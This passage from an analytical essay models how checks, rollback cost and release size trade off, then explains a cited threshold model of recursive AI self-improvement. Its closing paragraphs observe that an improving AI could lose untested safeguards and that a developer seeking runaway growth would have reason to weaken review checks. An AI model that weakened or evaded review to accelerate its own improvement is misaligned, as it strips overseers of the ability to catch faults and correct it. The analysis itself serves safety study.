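The remedy is to change the other quantities. Halving the share of broken releases that the checks miss would bring mC down from 20g to 10g, and releases of up to 23 changes would be worthwhile again. Easier rollback could have the same effect by halving C. More careful design would also work. If b fell from 0.05 to 0.025 while mC stayed at 20g, the best number of changes would rise from zero to 19.5.

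Weaker checks can also turn an average gain into a loss. Suppose a developer makes ten changes per release with mC at 10g, and one of the changes makes the checks miss twice as many faults. The average result goes from a gain of 1.97g to a loss of 2.04g, although the rate and quality of the changes are the same as before.

Large releases are attractive because the number of releases is limited. If the developer could make extra releases freely, it should put one change in each. With mC at 10g, 20 separate releases would gain 9g in total, compared with 0.75g for a single release containing the same 20 changes.

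Faults that arise only from combinations of changes would also favour smaller releases. If one in 500 pairs of changes breaks the system even though each change works alone, the best number of changes per release falls from 19.5 to about 13 when the checks miss nothing. Clustered faults would favour larger releases, because the same average number of faults would spoil fewer releases. The example also leaves out the slow accumulation of damage that drives Muller's ratchet, because it counts C only once for a missed fault and assumes that the fault doesn't make later ones more likely.

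### A threshold for growth

Some researchers use the word "threshold" for the point at which AI progress starts to feed on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives this idea a precise form. His threshold depends on three quantities. The recursive gain, a, is how much an increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research. The share of this gain that gets through evaluation, training and deployment into the next system is χ. The last quantity, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Together they give

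R = χa / σ

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. If R is below 1, its effect fades, much as an infection dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of the gain gets through, and then falls below 1 as research becomes harder. Artificial general intelligence arrives after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

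Error thresholds depend on how much a system changes per version, whereas the pace of research cancels out of Burtsev's threshold. Extra staff or computing power can speed up progress without moving R, because the difficulty of further progress then rises faster too. Capability also never falls in his main equation, since a failed evaluation lowers χ and only slows growth. The model therefore cannot show whether rapid self-modification damages a system.

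Other proposed thresholds, such as von Neumann's critical size, also concern growth. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes another from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who suggest that the level of complexity at which AI systems could evolve to become still more complex may matter more than human-level intelligence.

An AI system could be above Burtsev's threshold and still lose safeguards or other functions that nobody tests, just as the *E. coli* mutators lost unused abilities while adapting to glucose.

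Checks can reduce both growth and error. Suppose R is 1.2 and a developer introduces a stricter review that holds back a quarter of the gains. R falls to 0.9, and improvements no longer compound. Removing the review would restore R to 1.2 but let more faults through. A developer trying to start a self-amplifying process would therefore have a reason to weaken the checks just as the system began to change faster.
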